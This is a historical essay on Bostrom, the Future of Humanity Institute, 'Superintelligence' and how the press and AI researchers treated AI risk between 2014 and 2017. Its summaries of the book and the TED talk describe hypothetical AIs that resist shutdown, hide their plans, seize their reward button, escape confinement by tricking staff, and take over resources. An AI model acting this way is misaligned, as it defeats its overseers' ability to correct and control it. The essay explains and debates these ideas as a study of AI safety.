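# Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute as the public face of AI risk, 2014 to 2017

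## Bostrom, his institute and the argument of "Superintelligence"

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His main subject is existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. In July 2014 Oxford University Press published his book "Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies". In it he argues that machines far more intelligent than people could cause either outcome, and that someone has to work out how to control them before anyone builds one. Elon Musk recommended the book a month later. Over the next three years journalists came to associate the idea with Bostrom and FHI, though it was decades old and Bostrom had been writing about it since the 1990s.

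### From transhumanism to existential risk

In 1996 Bostrom, then a graduate student in London, joined an online discussion group run by the California-based Extropy Institute for transhumanists, people who favour using technology to transform human bodies and minds. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile, Khatchadourian (2015) describes members who hoped to use superintelligent machines to abolish death, upload their minds into computers and colonise the universe. By 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded a more academic body, the World Transhumanist Association. In his first paper on artificial superintelligence, from the same decade, Bostrom predicted that people would probably build such machines whether or not anyone could guarantee their safety. The paper's readers were mostly other transhumanists.

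In their history of existential risk research, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date the start of the field to Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. He formally defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

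Because of the second half of that definition, a comfortable world in which people carry on much as they are, and never develop into what Bostrom called posthumanity, counts as an existential disaster, while a world war from which humanity recovers does not. Permanently giving up advanced technology would therefore count as one too, which helps explain why he argued in his book for preparation and not for a ban.

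AI was not yet his main worry. The 2002 paper lists ways intelligent life might end suddenly, in rough order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Bostrom also wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster, from all the causes on his list combined, below 25%.

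Beard and Torres trace this way of thinking to transhumanism and to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so that adding happy people counts as a gain. In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom supposed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars and that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each, which makes 10²³ people per century. If extinction would prevent all those lives, total utilitarianism implies that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth more than almost anything one could do for people now alive. Not all utilitarians accept the premise that extra happy people count as a gain. Jan Narveson held that utilitarians favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The premise affects how much priority the problem deserves, but the argument of "Superintelligence" doesn't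 depend on it, because a machine that killed everybody would be a calamity on any ordinary moral view.

### FHI before 2014

James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology, paid for FHI's start in 2005 through a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford named after him. The initial term was three years. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls a small group that was short of money. It had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they all felt pressure to publish papers that other academics would recognise. Sandberg worked there from 2006 and warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased, but he has little reason to understate the institute's size.

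Much of FHI's early work was on subjects other than AI. Its first major project, ENHANCE, was funded by the European Union and ran from 2006 to 2008. It dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and Oxford's part covered memory, attention and other mental abilities. As late as 2011 the institute's most-cited paper was about cognitive enhancement, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg concedes that FHI did some research mainly for the funding. The institute also built up its research on global catastrophes. Its 2008 conference on the subject treated AI as one topic among several. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, who had published extensively on the dangers of AI.

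FHI changed its focus around 2011, by which time its staff had concluded that enhancement would matter little over the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and AI. In January 2011 it held its first conference explicitly about AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey, a former Google engineer, in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was the keynote speaker at another conference FHI hosted in September 2013.

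Bostrom's own writing had drifted the same way. In 2009 he began a book on existential risks in general, with chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other dangers. The AI chapter kept growing while several of the others came to seem less compelling, and eventually he pasted it into a new file. (Accounts differ on the date. Andersen (2013), in *Omens*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon, puts the start of the larger book in early 2012, which is hard to square with Sandberg's report that an early manuscript of "Superintelligence" went round the January 2011 conference.)

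### The argument, step by step

Khatchadourian judged that Bostrom did not intend "Superintelligence" to be deeply original, and that seems fair. Alan Turing had written in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some point, and Yudkowsky and others had developed the worry outside universities. Bostrom added the definitions and distinctions of analytic philosophy. His argument depends on five claims.

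Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a more demanding standard than human-level AI, which can do most human work about as well as people, and far more demanding than winning at chess. He sees no reason for machines to stop at the human level, because electronic hardware is free of many of the limits on brains. In Andersen's essay, Dewey gave the example of working memory. An average person can hold about seven items in mind at once, and a machine need not have that limit.

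The change may be fast. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Turing's, argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still. In an intelligence explosion, an AI keeps improving itself, each improvement makes the next easier, and it ends up far more intelligent than people. Bostrom had another reason to expect a surprise, which doesn't depend on self-improvement. Researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot. But the brains of the village idiot and the scientific genius are almost identical, so getting from one level to the other could take very little time, and nothing before then would have caused alarm.

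Bostrom argues that virtually any level of intelligence can be combined with virtually any final goal, even a silly one such as making paperclips. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and intelligence in this sense is skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. A machine could therefore understand human morality very well and use that understanding only to predict what people will do.

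Most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone switching it off. These are instrumental goals, useful as steps towards something else. Bostrom's list also includes improving one's own intelligence and keeping one's present goals unchanged, and he calls this pattern instrumental convergence. A system doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off.

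So before a superintelligent machine exists, people must solve the control problem, which is how to ensure that the machine does what its makers want. Bostrom considered confining it or fitting tripwires that shut it down, but he doubted that any confinement would hold forever. Good behaviour in testing, while the machine is still weak, may also be poor evidence of good behaviour later. Dewey imagined a question-answering machine whose reward is the press of a button. It gives excellent answers for years, because good answers earn presses, until it has the power to seize the button and defend it against everyone. Bostrom feared that solving the control problem would take longer than building the machine.

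One of the book's examples shows how the claims fit together. A system has a single final goal, to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved in 2014. It begins at about the level of a good mathematician. A better mathematician is more likely to succeed, so it repeatedly improves its own code until it is far more capable than its makers. Nothing in this process gives it any concern for people. Calculation needs hardware, which takes matter and energy, so the system starts converting the Earth into computing equipment. Its makers want to switch it off, but it has prepared for that because it can't settle the hypothesis while it is off, and it may have hidden its plans until nobody could interfere. The makers' real chance to change the outcome was therefore before they started the system.

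Bostrom had used nearly the same example in 2002, in which a superintelligence asked to solve a problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Giving the machine a kinder goal would not obviously help. Andersen suggests that a machine told to maximise human happiness might keep everyone's bloodstream full of heroin in non-lethal doses.

### What Bostrom hedged

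"Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," Bostrom writes, and an endnote adds that he does not know which ones. The joke is also a fair description of his argument, which depends on several uncertain claims all being true. He gave no date for human-level AI, which he thought might be years, decades or centuries away, and he did not say that catastrophe was certain. His case holds if the risk is big enough to justify work now, and in 2002 he had written that even a 1% chance of existential disaster would merit very serious attention. Doubting some of the five claims is therefore not enough to answer him, although critics went on to argue that the doubts were large enough, or the prospect remote enough, to leave the problem for later.

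"Superintelligence" opens with a fable. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl as a servant and go looking for an egg. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning how to tame owls first, but the others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

Bostrom hedges consistently in "Superintelligence", but his tone varies. Khatchadourian noticed "moments of messianic urgency" in an otherwise analytical text, and Bostrom compares humanity, faced with an intelligence explosion, to small children playing with a bomb. A reader who remembered only that comparison would overestimate how confident Bostrom was in his claims.

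### The subject in the press before July 2014

Science and ideas journalism had already covered Bostrom and his worry. In *Human Extinction* (2012), he told The Atlantic that machine intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could lead to new kinds of weapons. In an essay published by Aeon on 25 February 2013, Andersen wrote that Bostrom drew "an unusual amount of press attention for a professional philosopher". Bostrom had given a keynote talk at a US State Department conference, and he and Stephen Hawking were both advising a new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

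A long stretch of "Omens" is about AI, much of it in Dewey's words, but the essay also covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, engineered microbes and the absence of aliens. Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct* retold the essay as a ranked list of dangers, while io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* presented it as a story about the intelligence explosion. The Future of Humanity Institute said on its website that the essay had been "very popular", without giving figures.

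Two months later Coughlan (2013), in *How are humans going to become extinct?*, reported on FHI for the BBC. The article covered AI alongside synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Dewey explained the intelligence explosion, and Bostrom likened new technology to a dangerous weapon in the hands of a child, an early version of the bomb metaphor. He complained that existential risk was "not on people's radars". The article's evidence was that academics had published more papers on snowboarding than on human extinction in the previous year.

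In October 2013, the American author James Barrat published "Our Final Invention", a popular book wholly about the danger of superintelligent AI. Barrat described the intelligence explosion, argued that any sufficiently complex goal-driven system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, and interviewed Yudkowsky, among others. A Washington Post columnist wrote about the book. Gary Marcus, writing for the New Yorker's website, doubted the claim about self-protection, since no existing AI had such drives, but thought Barrat was right to raise the question. Most of the argument of "Superintelligence" was therefore in print nine months before Bostrom's book came out, so its content alone cannot explain why Bostrom, rather than Barrat, became the standard reference.

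Judging how far Bostrom became the public face of AI risk, and with what effect, requires several kinds of evidence. Articles, interviews and broadcasts show what audiences heard and which of his caveats reached them. They are a poor guide to typical coverage, because people remember the pieces that did well. Replies by AI researchers and commentators show where informed people disagreed, but people who write rebuttals are a self-selected group. Surveys of researchers partly correct for that, provided one checks who responded and how each survey defined human-level AI.

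Researchers can measure scale by counting. In a content analysis, they sample news articles and code each for features such as topic, tone and people quoted. Opinion polls track what the public believed. Institutional records track grants, staff and events, including those of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit founded in 2014 that organised an open letter on AI in January 2015 and distributed Musk's research grants. These figures are better evidence of when attention changed than of why. Coverage of AI risk could have risen after July 2014 because of Bostrom's book, because of Musk, or because AI had begun to improve quickly, and the article counts would look much the same in each case.

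## What the press, the TED talk and the profiles said

Hawking's first big warning about AI came out two months before "Superintelligence" and did not mention Bostrom. On 1 May 2014 the Independent, a British newspaper, ran *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Hawking, Stuart Russell and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was timed to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about superhuman AI. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and cited Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. They thought the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can. They argued that people would surely prepare if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, but that hardly anyone was preparing for AI.

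The four authors named FHI once, in a list of four non-profit institutes doing serious work on the problem. Their warning was independent of the book, but they had ties to the people around it. Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Bostrom also advised.

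The Independent's headline named only Hawking, leaving out Russell, the one AI researcher among the four. By 5 May the blog Neatorama had a stronger headline, *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (Alex, 2014). The article itself is less alarming and mentions the end of war, disease and poverty among the possible benefits.

### The reviews and Musk's tweet

Early reviewers mostly thought the book important but hard to read. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a July review for a popular-science blog, Clegg gave it three stars and warned that it reads like a textbook after the first handful of chapters. The science editor of the Financial Times complained of "opaque language", according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the book, *Superintelligence* (2021). Tom Chivers of the Telegraph also found it difficult, though rewarding. The Guardian's reviewer pointed out that existing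 machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, but advised against dismissing the possibility of superintelligence. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2014) was the warmest, calling the book "terribly important" and promising a series of blog posts on everything he couldn't fit into his review. Academic journals took longer. Brundage submitted his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), to the journal Futures in September 2014, and it was published the following August.

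Later profiles call "Superintelligence" a New York Times bestseller. According to Wikipedia, it ranked 17th on the newspaper's list of science books for August 2014. On 3 August, Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told his Twitter followers that the book was "worth reading" and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet he hoped that people were not merely the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main one). He called this "increasingly probable", a stronger claim than Bostrom had made.

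Musk had named both author and title, so this was a real endorsement. But he was already worried about AI in June, when he told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious mainly to keep an eye on the field, where he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome". He also brought up *The Terminator*, the film series in which a military AI tries to wipe out humanity. Unless he had seen an early copy of the book, it gave him something to recommend but was not the source of his fear.

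Neither tweet mentions robots, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on them, but the headlines added them. Pasick still explained much of the argument in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. He quoted Bostrom's view that people might manage to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but would probably find it easier to build one that values only calculating the digits of pi. He also quoted Daniel Dewey and Stuart Armstrong, both of FHI. IBTimes' *Elon Musk* covered much less of the argument and wrongly said that the book "involves a robot uprising".

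At an MIT symposium in October, Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* connected the remark to his summer reading and mentioned Bostrom, the book and FHI. It also quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who thought people would probably pollute the Earth beyond repair long before anyone got such machines to work.

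### Hawking, the open letter and Gates

Hawking's most quoted sentence on the subject came almost by accident, after a BBC interviewer asked him in December 2014 about his new speech system, which included a basic form of AI. Hawking praised the AI that already existed, then said that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, omitted the word "full". The story quoted a more optimistic software developer and mentioned Musk, but not Bostrom.

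Hawking had given only the part of the case about an intelligence explosion, which explains how machines might overtake people. Bostrom's claims about goals are needed to explain why that would be dangerous. Without them, the threat sounds like a contest between two species, which is easy to illustrate with a film. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared the scenario to the "Terminator" movies. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* began with a "robot revolution".

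The next big story was an open letter that Bostrom signed along with many others. It followed a closed meeting in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute (FLI) held for AI researchers, lawyers and people who worked on AI safety. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER in Cambridge, dates the letter to 11 January and counts over 70 researchers among the first signatories.

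*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, is mild. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That is close to the control problem, but they did not mention superintelligence or extinction. People who disagreed sharply about Bostrom's argument could all sign this request for research. Bostrom signed it with four FHI colleagues, and so did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, who publicly dismissed fears of machine intelligence.

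The signatories had asked for more research, but the BBC reported the letter as *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, with a clip of Hawking's December warning. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, written for the technology site CNET, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might enslave people, though he put it decades away. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* attacked both stories for relying on Musk and Hawking and quoting nobody who had helped to write the letter. The criticism seems right, and it applies to more than these two stories. FLI didn't seem to mind. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, listed CNET, the BBC and Popular Science together among fifteen outlets that had covered the letter.

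Later that month Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, took questions from Reddit users. One asked how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates replied. He expected machines to do many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* reported that he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others". Bostrom may have been one of the others, but Gates did not name him there. The Reddit user's question used Bostrom's vocabulary.

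In Australia, The New Daily ran the story as *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015). The headline of The Week's *Bill Gates* included "Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans" but left out his timescale of decades. The article did report that Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, had just said the opposite. Gates did not endorse Bostrom's book until March, when he told Robin Li, head of the Chinese internet company Baidu, that he would "highly recommend" it.

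Musk's tweet and Gates's remark to Li endorsed "Superintelligence", but Hawking's two warnings and Gates's Reddit answer did not. Press coverage soon blurred this distinction. Each new story listed the earlier famous names, so a reader could easily conclude that all three men were repeating Bostrom.

Bostrom was unhappy with the level of discussion. The website Edge used to ask a large group of intellectuals one question a year, and its 2015 question was about machines that think. In his reply, *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that people turn any complex new idea into "a familiar cliché" and that "for some bizarre reason" they feel they must talk about science fiction. He wrote that machines were still very bad at thinking except in narrow domains, that nobody knew how far off superintelligence was, and that it could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen. He also wrote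 that the control problem might even turn out to have an easy solution, a possibility that few of the news stories mentioned.

Musk, like the journalists, brought up science-fiction films, and he did so unprompted. The Oxford Martin School, of which FHI was part, did too, mentioning *The Terminator* in the first sentence of its own interview with Bostrom, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014).

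### The TED talk

On 27 April 2015 TED, which puts short conference talks online, posted a talk in which Bostrom made the case himself. It lasts sixteen and a half minutes, and Amara's transcript is titled *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*

Bostrom began his TED talk by saying that if the Earth had formed one year ago, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. (On that scale, a second is roughly 140 years.) A graph of world output over 10,000 years is nearly flat and then rises sharply. Bostrom said that people think of the present as normal but it is an anomaly, and he asked what caused it.

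Technology is the immediate cause, and the human brain made technology possible. Bostrom showed the audience Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, and Edward Witten, a leading string theorist. Their brains are built in much the same way. Only about 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor, too few for evolution to have added much complicated machinery. Fairly minor changes therefore took humans from broken branches to intercontinental missiles, and another change in whatever does the thinking could matter as much.

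He then said that AI researchers had moved from writing rules by hand to building programs that learn from data, though AI was still "nowhere near" a person's general ability to learn and plan. He cited his survey of experts, whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 or 2050, but immediately added that nobody really knows. He was more confident about the physical advantages of computers. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches a billion times a second, about five million times as often. Signals travel along nerves at 100 metres a second at most, and in computers at up to the speed of light. A computer also doesn't have to fit inside a skull as a brain does, and can be the size of a warehouse.

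In his TED talk, Bostrom said that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein or Witten at the other. He replaced it with the scale from his book, which puts the two very close together. He said AI would probably rush past both: "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station".

To explain the danger, Bostrom showed the picture that he said accompanied every newspaper article about the future of AI. He asked the audience to forget Hollywood and think of intelligence as a process that steers the future towards some result. If the goal is to make people smile, a weak machine tells jokes, but a superintelligent one takes control of the world and sticks electrodes into people's faces. He called this a cartoon example and compared it to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. He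 concluded that anyone who gives a powerful machine a goal should make sure it covers everything people care about.

Bostrom doubted that people could just switch the machine off. He pointed out that the Neanderthals had reasons to switch off humanity but hadn't done so, and that an intelligent opponent anticipates threats. He didn't expect a sealed computer to hold the machine for long either, because hackers already get past such barriers, often by tricking an employee. He proposed building a machine that shares human values. Nobody could write those values out in full, so the machine would have to use its intelligence to learn them. He was "fairly optimistic" that this could work, but warned that somebody might build superintelligence before anyone had made it safe. He asked people to solve as much of the control problem as they could in advance, though he admitted that some of it might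 have to wait until they knew how the machine would be built.

The talk includes all five of the book's claims and a surprising number of its hedges. It mostly omits alternatives that Bostrom considers in the book: superintelligence through copied or enhanced human brains, slow transitions, and worlds in which several powerful machines compete. The talk describes only one route and one fast transition. Bostrom also sounded surer in places than he did in the book, saying that the machine passes Witten "a few moments later" and escapes from its box "sooner or later". But he never used the words "existential risk" or "extinction", which most of the headlines had been about. The full talk gave a better account of the argument than any of the news stories about Musk, Hawking and Gates.

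### "The Doomsday Invention"

Khatchadourian's profile in the New Yorker of 23 November 2015 is the fullest portrait of Bostrom from these years. Khatchadourian spent time at FHI, where two meeting rooms are named after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers who each helped to prevent a nuclear war. Bostrom was reluctant to let him watch a discussion, but Khatchadourian eventually sat in while half a dozen staff debated whether a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in extinction. The discussion was not about AI, and FHI's work was still broader than its public image suggested.

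Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom had acquired "the status of a sage" among the leaders of Silicon Valley. He told Bostrom's life as a conversion story, in which a bored Swedish teenager finds Nietzsche and Schopenhauer in a library, joins the transhumanists and ends up addressing scientists at the Royal Society. He also reported that Bostrom drank his lunch from a blender to save time, kept fourteen lamps in his office and avoided shaking hands. Bostrom wore an ankle band with contact details for Alcor, an Arizona company that would freeze his body when he died.

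Khatchadourian quoted an old friend who traced Bostrom's interest in science to a desire to live forever, and Jaron Lanier, a technology writer at Microsoft, who said the whole subject was "really about religion". The motives suggested by these remarks and by the ankle band may explain why Bostrom took up the question, but they have no bearing on whether a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. A profile built around one man's longings makes it easy to confuse his motives with the merits of the argument.

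Khatchadourian was otherwise fair to both sides. He introduced the sceptics within the first few paragraphs, said that most of them worked in AI, and noted that the press had caricatured both sides. He gave Etzioni two passages, and in one Etzioni conceded that his field must someday face Bostrom's questions. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of AI at Stanford, called it "ridiculous" to discuss them so early. Russell then answered with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper, took an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

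In the article's account of a Royal Society meeting, Bostrom spoke to a hall full of AI researchers. He avoided the subject of existential risk and told them it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. A man in the audience objected that people can't even control computer worms. Bostrom said he was a little frustrated that some people thought control was hopeless and others thought it would take care of itself, since both groups then had an excuse to do nothing.

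Afterwards he talked to Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, the technique behind AI's recent progress. Hinton expected no human-like AI before 2070 and thought governments would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he continued the research, and Hinton said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton replied that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He agreed with the sceptics about timing but was at least as gloomy as Bostrom about control, so he would not have fitted a news story that sorted people into alarmists and optimists.

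### FHI in the news, 2016 and 2017

The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published a profile of Bostrom by Tim Adams in June 2016. Adams quoted Bostrom's line about children playing with a bomb, and the headline used the comparison too. Khatchadourian had put the same passage in his second paragraph, so two long profiles had now featured it prominently. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press, Nerlich (2023) quotes Adams's impression that for Bostrom the bomb's "faint ticking never completely goes away". The Observer also introduced the danger as "sentient machines", although Bostrom's argument applies equally to machines that feel nothing.

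A Financial Times feature that summer ran a group photograph of FHI's staff and quoted a fellow Oxford academic who complained that runaway superintelligence "would not even be in the top 10" of existential threats. The academic had worked with Bostrom and did not want to be named criticising him, a precaution few sources on this subject would have needed two years earlier.

That same June, the press covered FHI research in which Bostrom had no part. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind had written a technical paper about how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to resist interruption. They called the operator's control a "big red button", a phrase that delighted reporters. Although Armstrong worked at FHI, the BBC's headline was about Google, the name readers knew, developing a "kill switch" for AI.

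FHI's staff had mixed feelings about publicity. Sandberg recalls that the institute never had trouble interesting the public, and that staff often worried about too much exposure, which took up time and could start "cascades of misunderstanding". His examples include a Telegraph headline about a search for three "boffins" to save the world from an "AI apocalypse" and one in the Sun about hibernating robotic aliens. He calls the headlines amusing, and adds that some of his colleagues enjoyed outreach and thought it part of an academic's job.

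These pieces can't show how typical they were or whom they persuaded, but Nerlich's survey gives some idea of who else the press mentioned with Bostrom. From 2015, British articles on AI and existential risk mentioned Musk more often, alongside Bostrom and Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre.

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, and filmed a panel called "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" The panellists included Bostrom, Musk, Russell, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Selman had helped to run a meeting on the long-term future of AI, also at Asilomar, in 2009. He had told Khatchadourian that the mood then was that the subject was interesting but "it's not going to happen".

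## What AI researchers and commentators replied

In early 2016 Bostrom spoke in Phoenix at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body for AI researchers. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, called him the most controversial speaker there in recent memory. Conitzer was a computer scientist at Duke University and held one of the research grants Musk had funded. After the talk, he saw colleagues complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others asked for open minds, but none that he saw endorsed Bostrom's ideas, and he assumed that most of the field were indifferent and went back to work.

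He attributed much of this to the field's history. Early AI researchers promised far too much, and they lost money and reputation when their programs failed on real problems. Their successors won back respect by working on narrow problems with measurable results, and learned to avoid anything that sounded like hype. In a panel after the talk, Etzioni got a supportive laugh by remarking that Bostrom had presented no data, though he granted that there could hardly be any on this subject. Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI's president, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiments could test the idea.

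### Too far away to study

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of Baidu, told a conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He conceded that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about, and he didn't mind other people starting committees on the question, but he didn't want to sit on one. He expected AI to take people's jobs within a couple of years, and suggested paying people to study. In an interview a year earlier, he had said that he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he was building to the dangers Musk and Hawking described (Splinter, *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*).

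Feigenbaum told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Etzioni had written a short paper on these questions decades before and concluded that they were too remote to think about productively. His objection is better, because early work on controlling a future AI may be wasted if nobody knows what it will look like, whereas distance alone is a poor reason to wait.

Russell often answered with the story of Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story is a good warning against overconfidence, but it is a single case, chosen because the expert was wrong. The history of AI has many examples of the opposite mistake, in which experts expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, announced that machines would reach human intelligence "in a visible future".

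A stronger reply doesn't depend on human-level AI being close. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that it would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. But it argued that making such machines safe would take several decades, so research should start anyway. If the work takes thirty years, anyone who sees even a 10% chance of human-level AI within that time has a reason to begin now. David McAllester, who led the long-term panel at the 2009 Asilomar meeting, told Khatchadourian that it would feel like hubris to be 99% certain of fifty safe years.

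Etzioni also doubted whether early work could achieve anything. Armstrong and Orseau's 2016 paper on interrupting a learning machine showed that researchers could at least state part of the control problem precisely, but nobody could show that the paper's solution would hold for a superintelligent machine.

The roboticist Alan Winfield thought the danger improbable because it requires so many things to go wrong. In a passage quoted by Scientific American, he listed five conditions: people build human-level AI, it comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to pull the plug. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. That is improbable, but it is three times the 1% that Bostrom thought would merit very serious attention. The conditions aren't independent, though,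 because a machine that has met the first four is much better placed to stop anyone pulling the plug.

### Can intelligence explode?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, criticised Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other. Kelly thinks of intelligence as many kinds of thinking, which each species combines differently. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Without a single scale, he argued, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

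*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), uses a baseball analogy to argue that a machine could surpass people even if intelligence is made up of separate skills. A centre fielder has to run, throw and hit, which are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is better than an ordinary person at all three.

Most of Bostrom's argument survives Kelly's objection. He defined superintelligence by performance in virtually all domains, so one can compare machines and people domain by domain without adding up a total. His claims about goals require only that a machine be good at achieving them. The objection does weaken the picture of the village idiot standing next to Einstein, and the prediction that machines would pass both almost at once. The Princeton post's author expected machines to overtake people gradually,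 in one skill after another. If so, people should get more warning than Bostrom feared, though it would matter a lot whether machines learned to deceive people before or after they learned everyday tasks such as folding laundry.

Kelly's other points are harder to answer. He could find no evidence that AI was improving exponentially. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for some, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. In an intelligence explosion, by contrast, each improvement would have to make the next one easier. Selman made a similar point to Popular Science, saying computer scientists know that the difficulty of many problems grows so fast that even enormous resources bring little progress. Kelly also mocked "thinkism", the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He argued that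 nobody, however clever, will cure ageing without slow experiments on living cells. These arguments make a very fast explosion less likely, but they don't rule out machines that become superintelligent over decades, which would still need suitable goals.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, warned in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review against judging a machine's competence from its performance. We can safely assume that a person who says a photograph shows people playing frisbee knows roughly how far a frisbee flies, but we can't assume the same of a program that produces that caption. Brooks also expected people to adapt as machines improved, so that no superintelligence would take the world by surprise. Bostrom would have to reply that a capable machine might hide its plans, which nobody could test in 2017.

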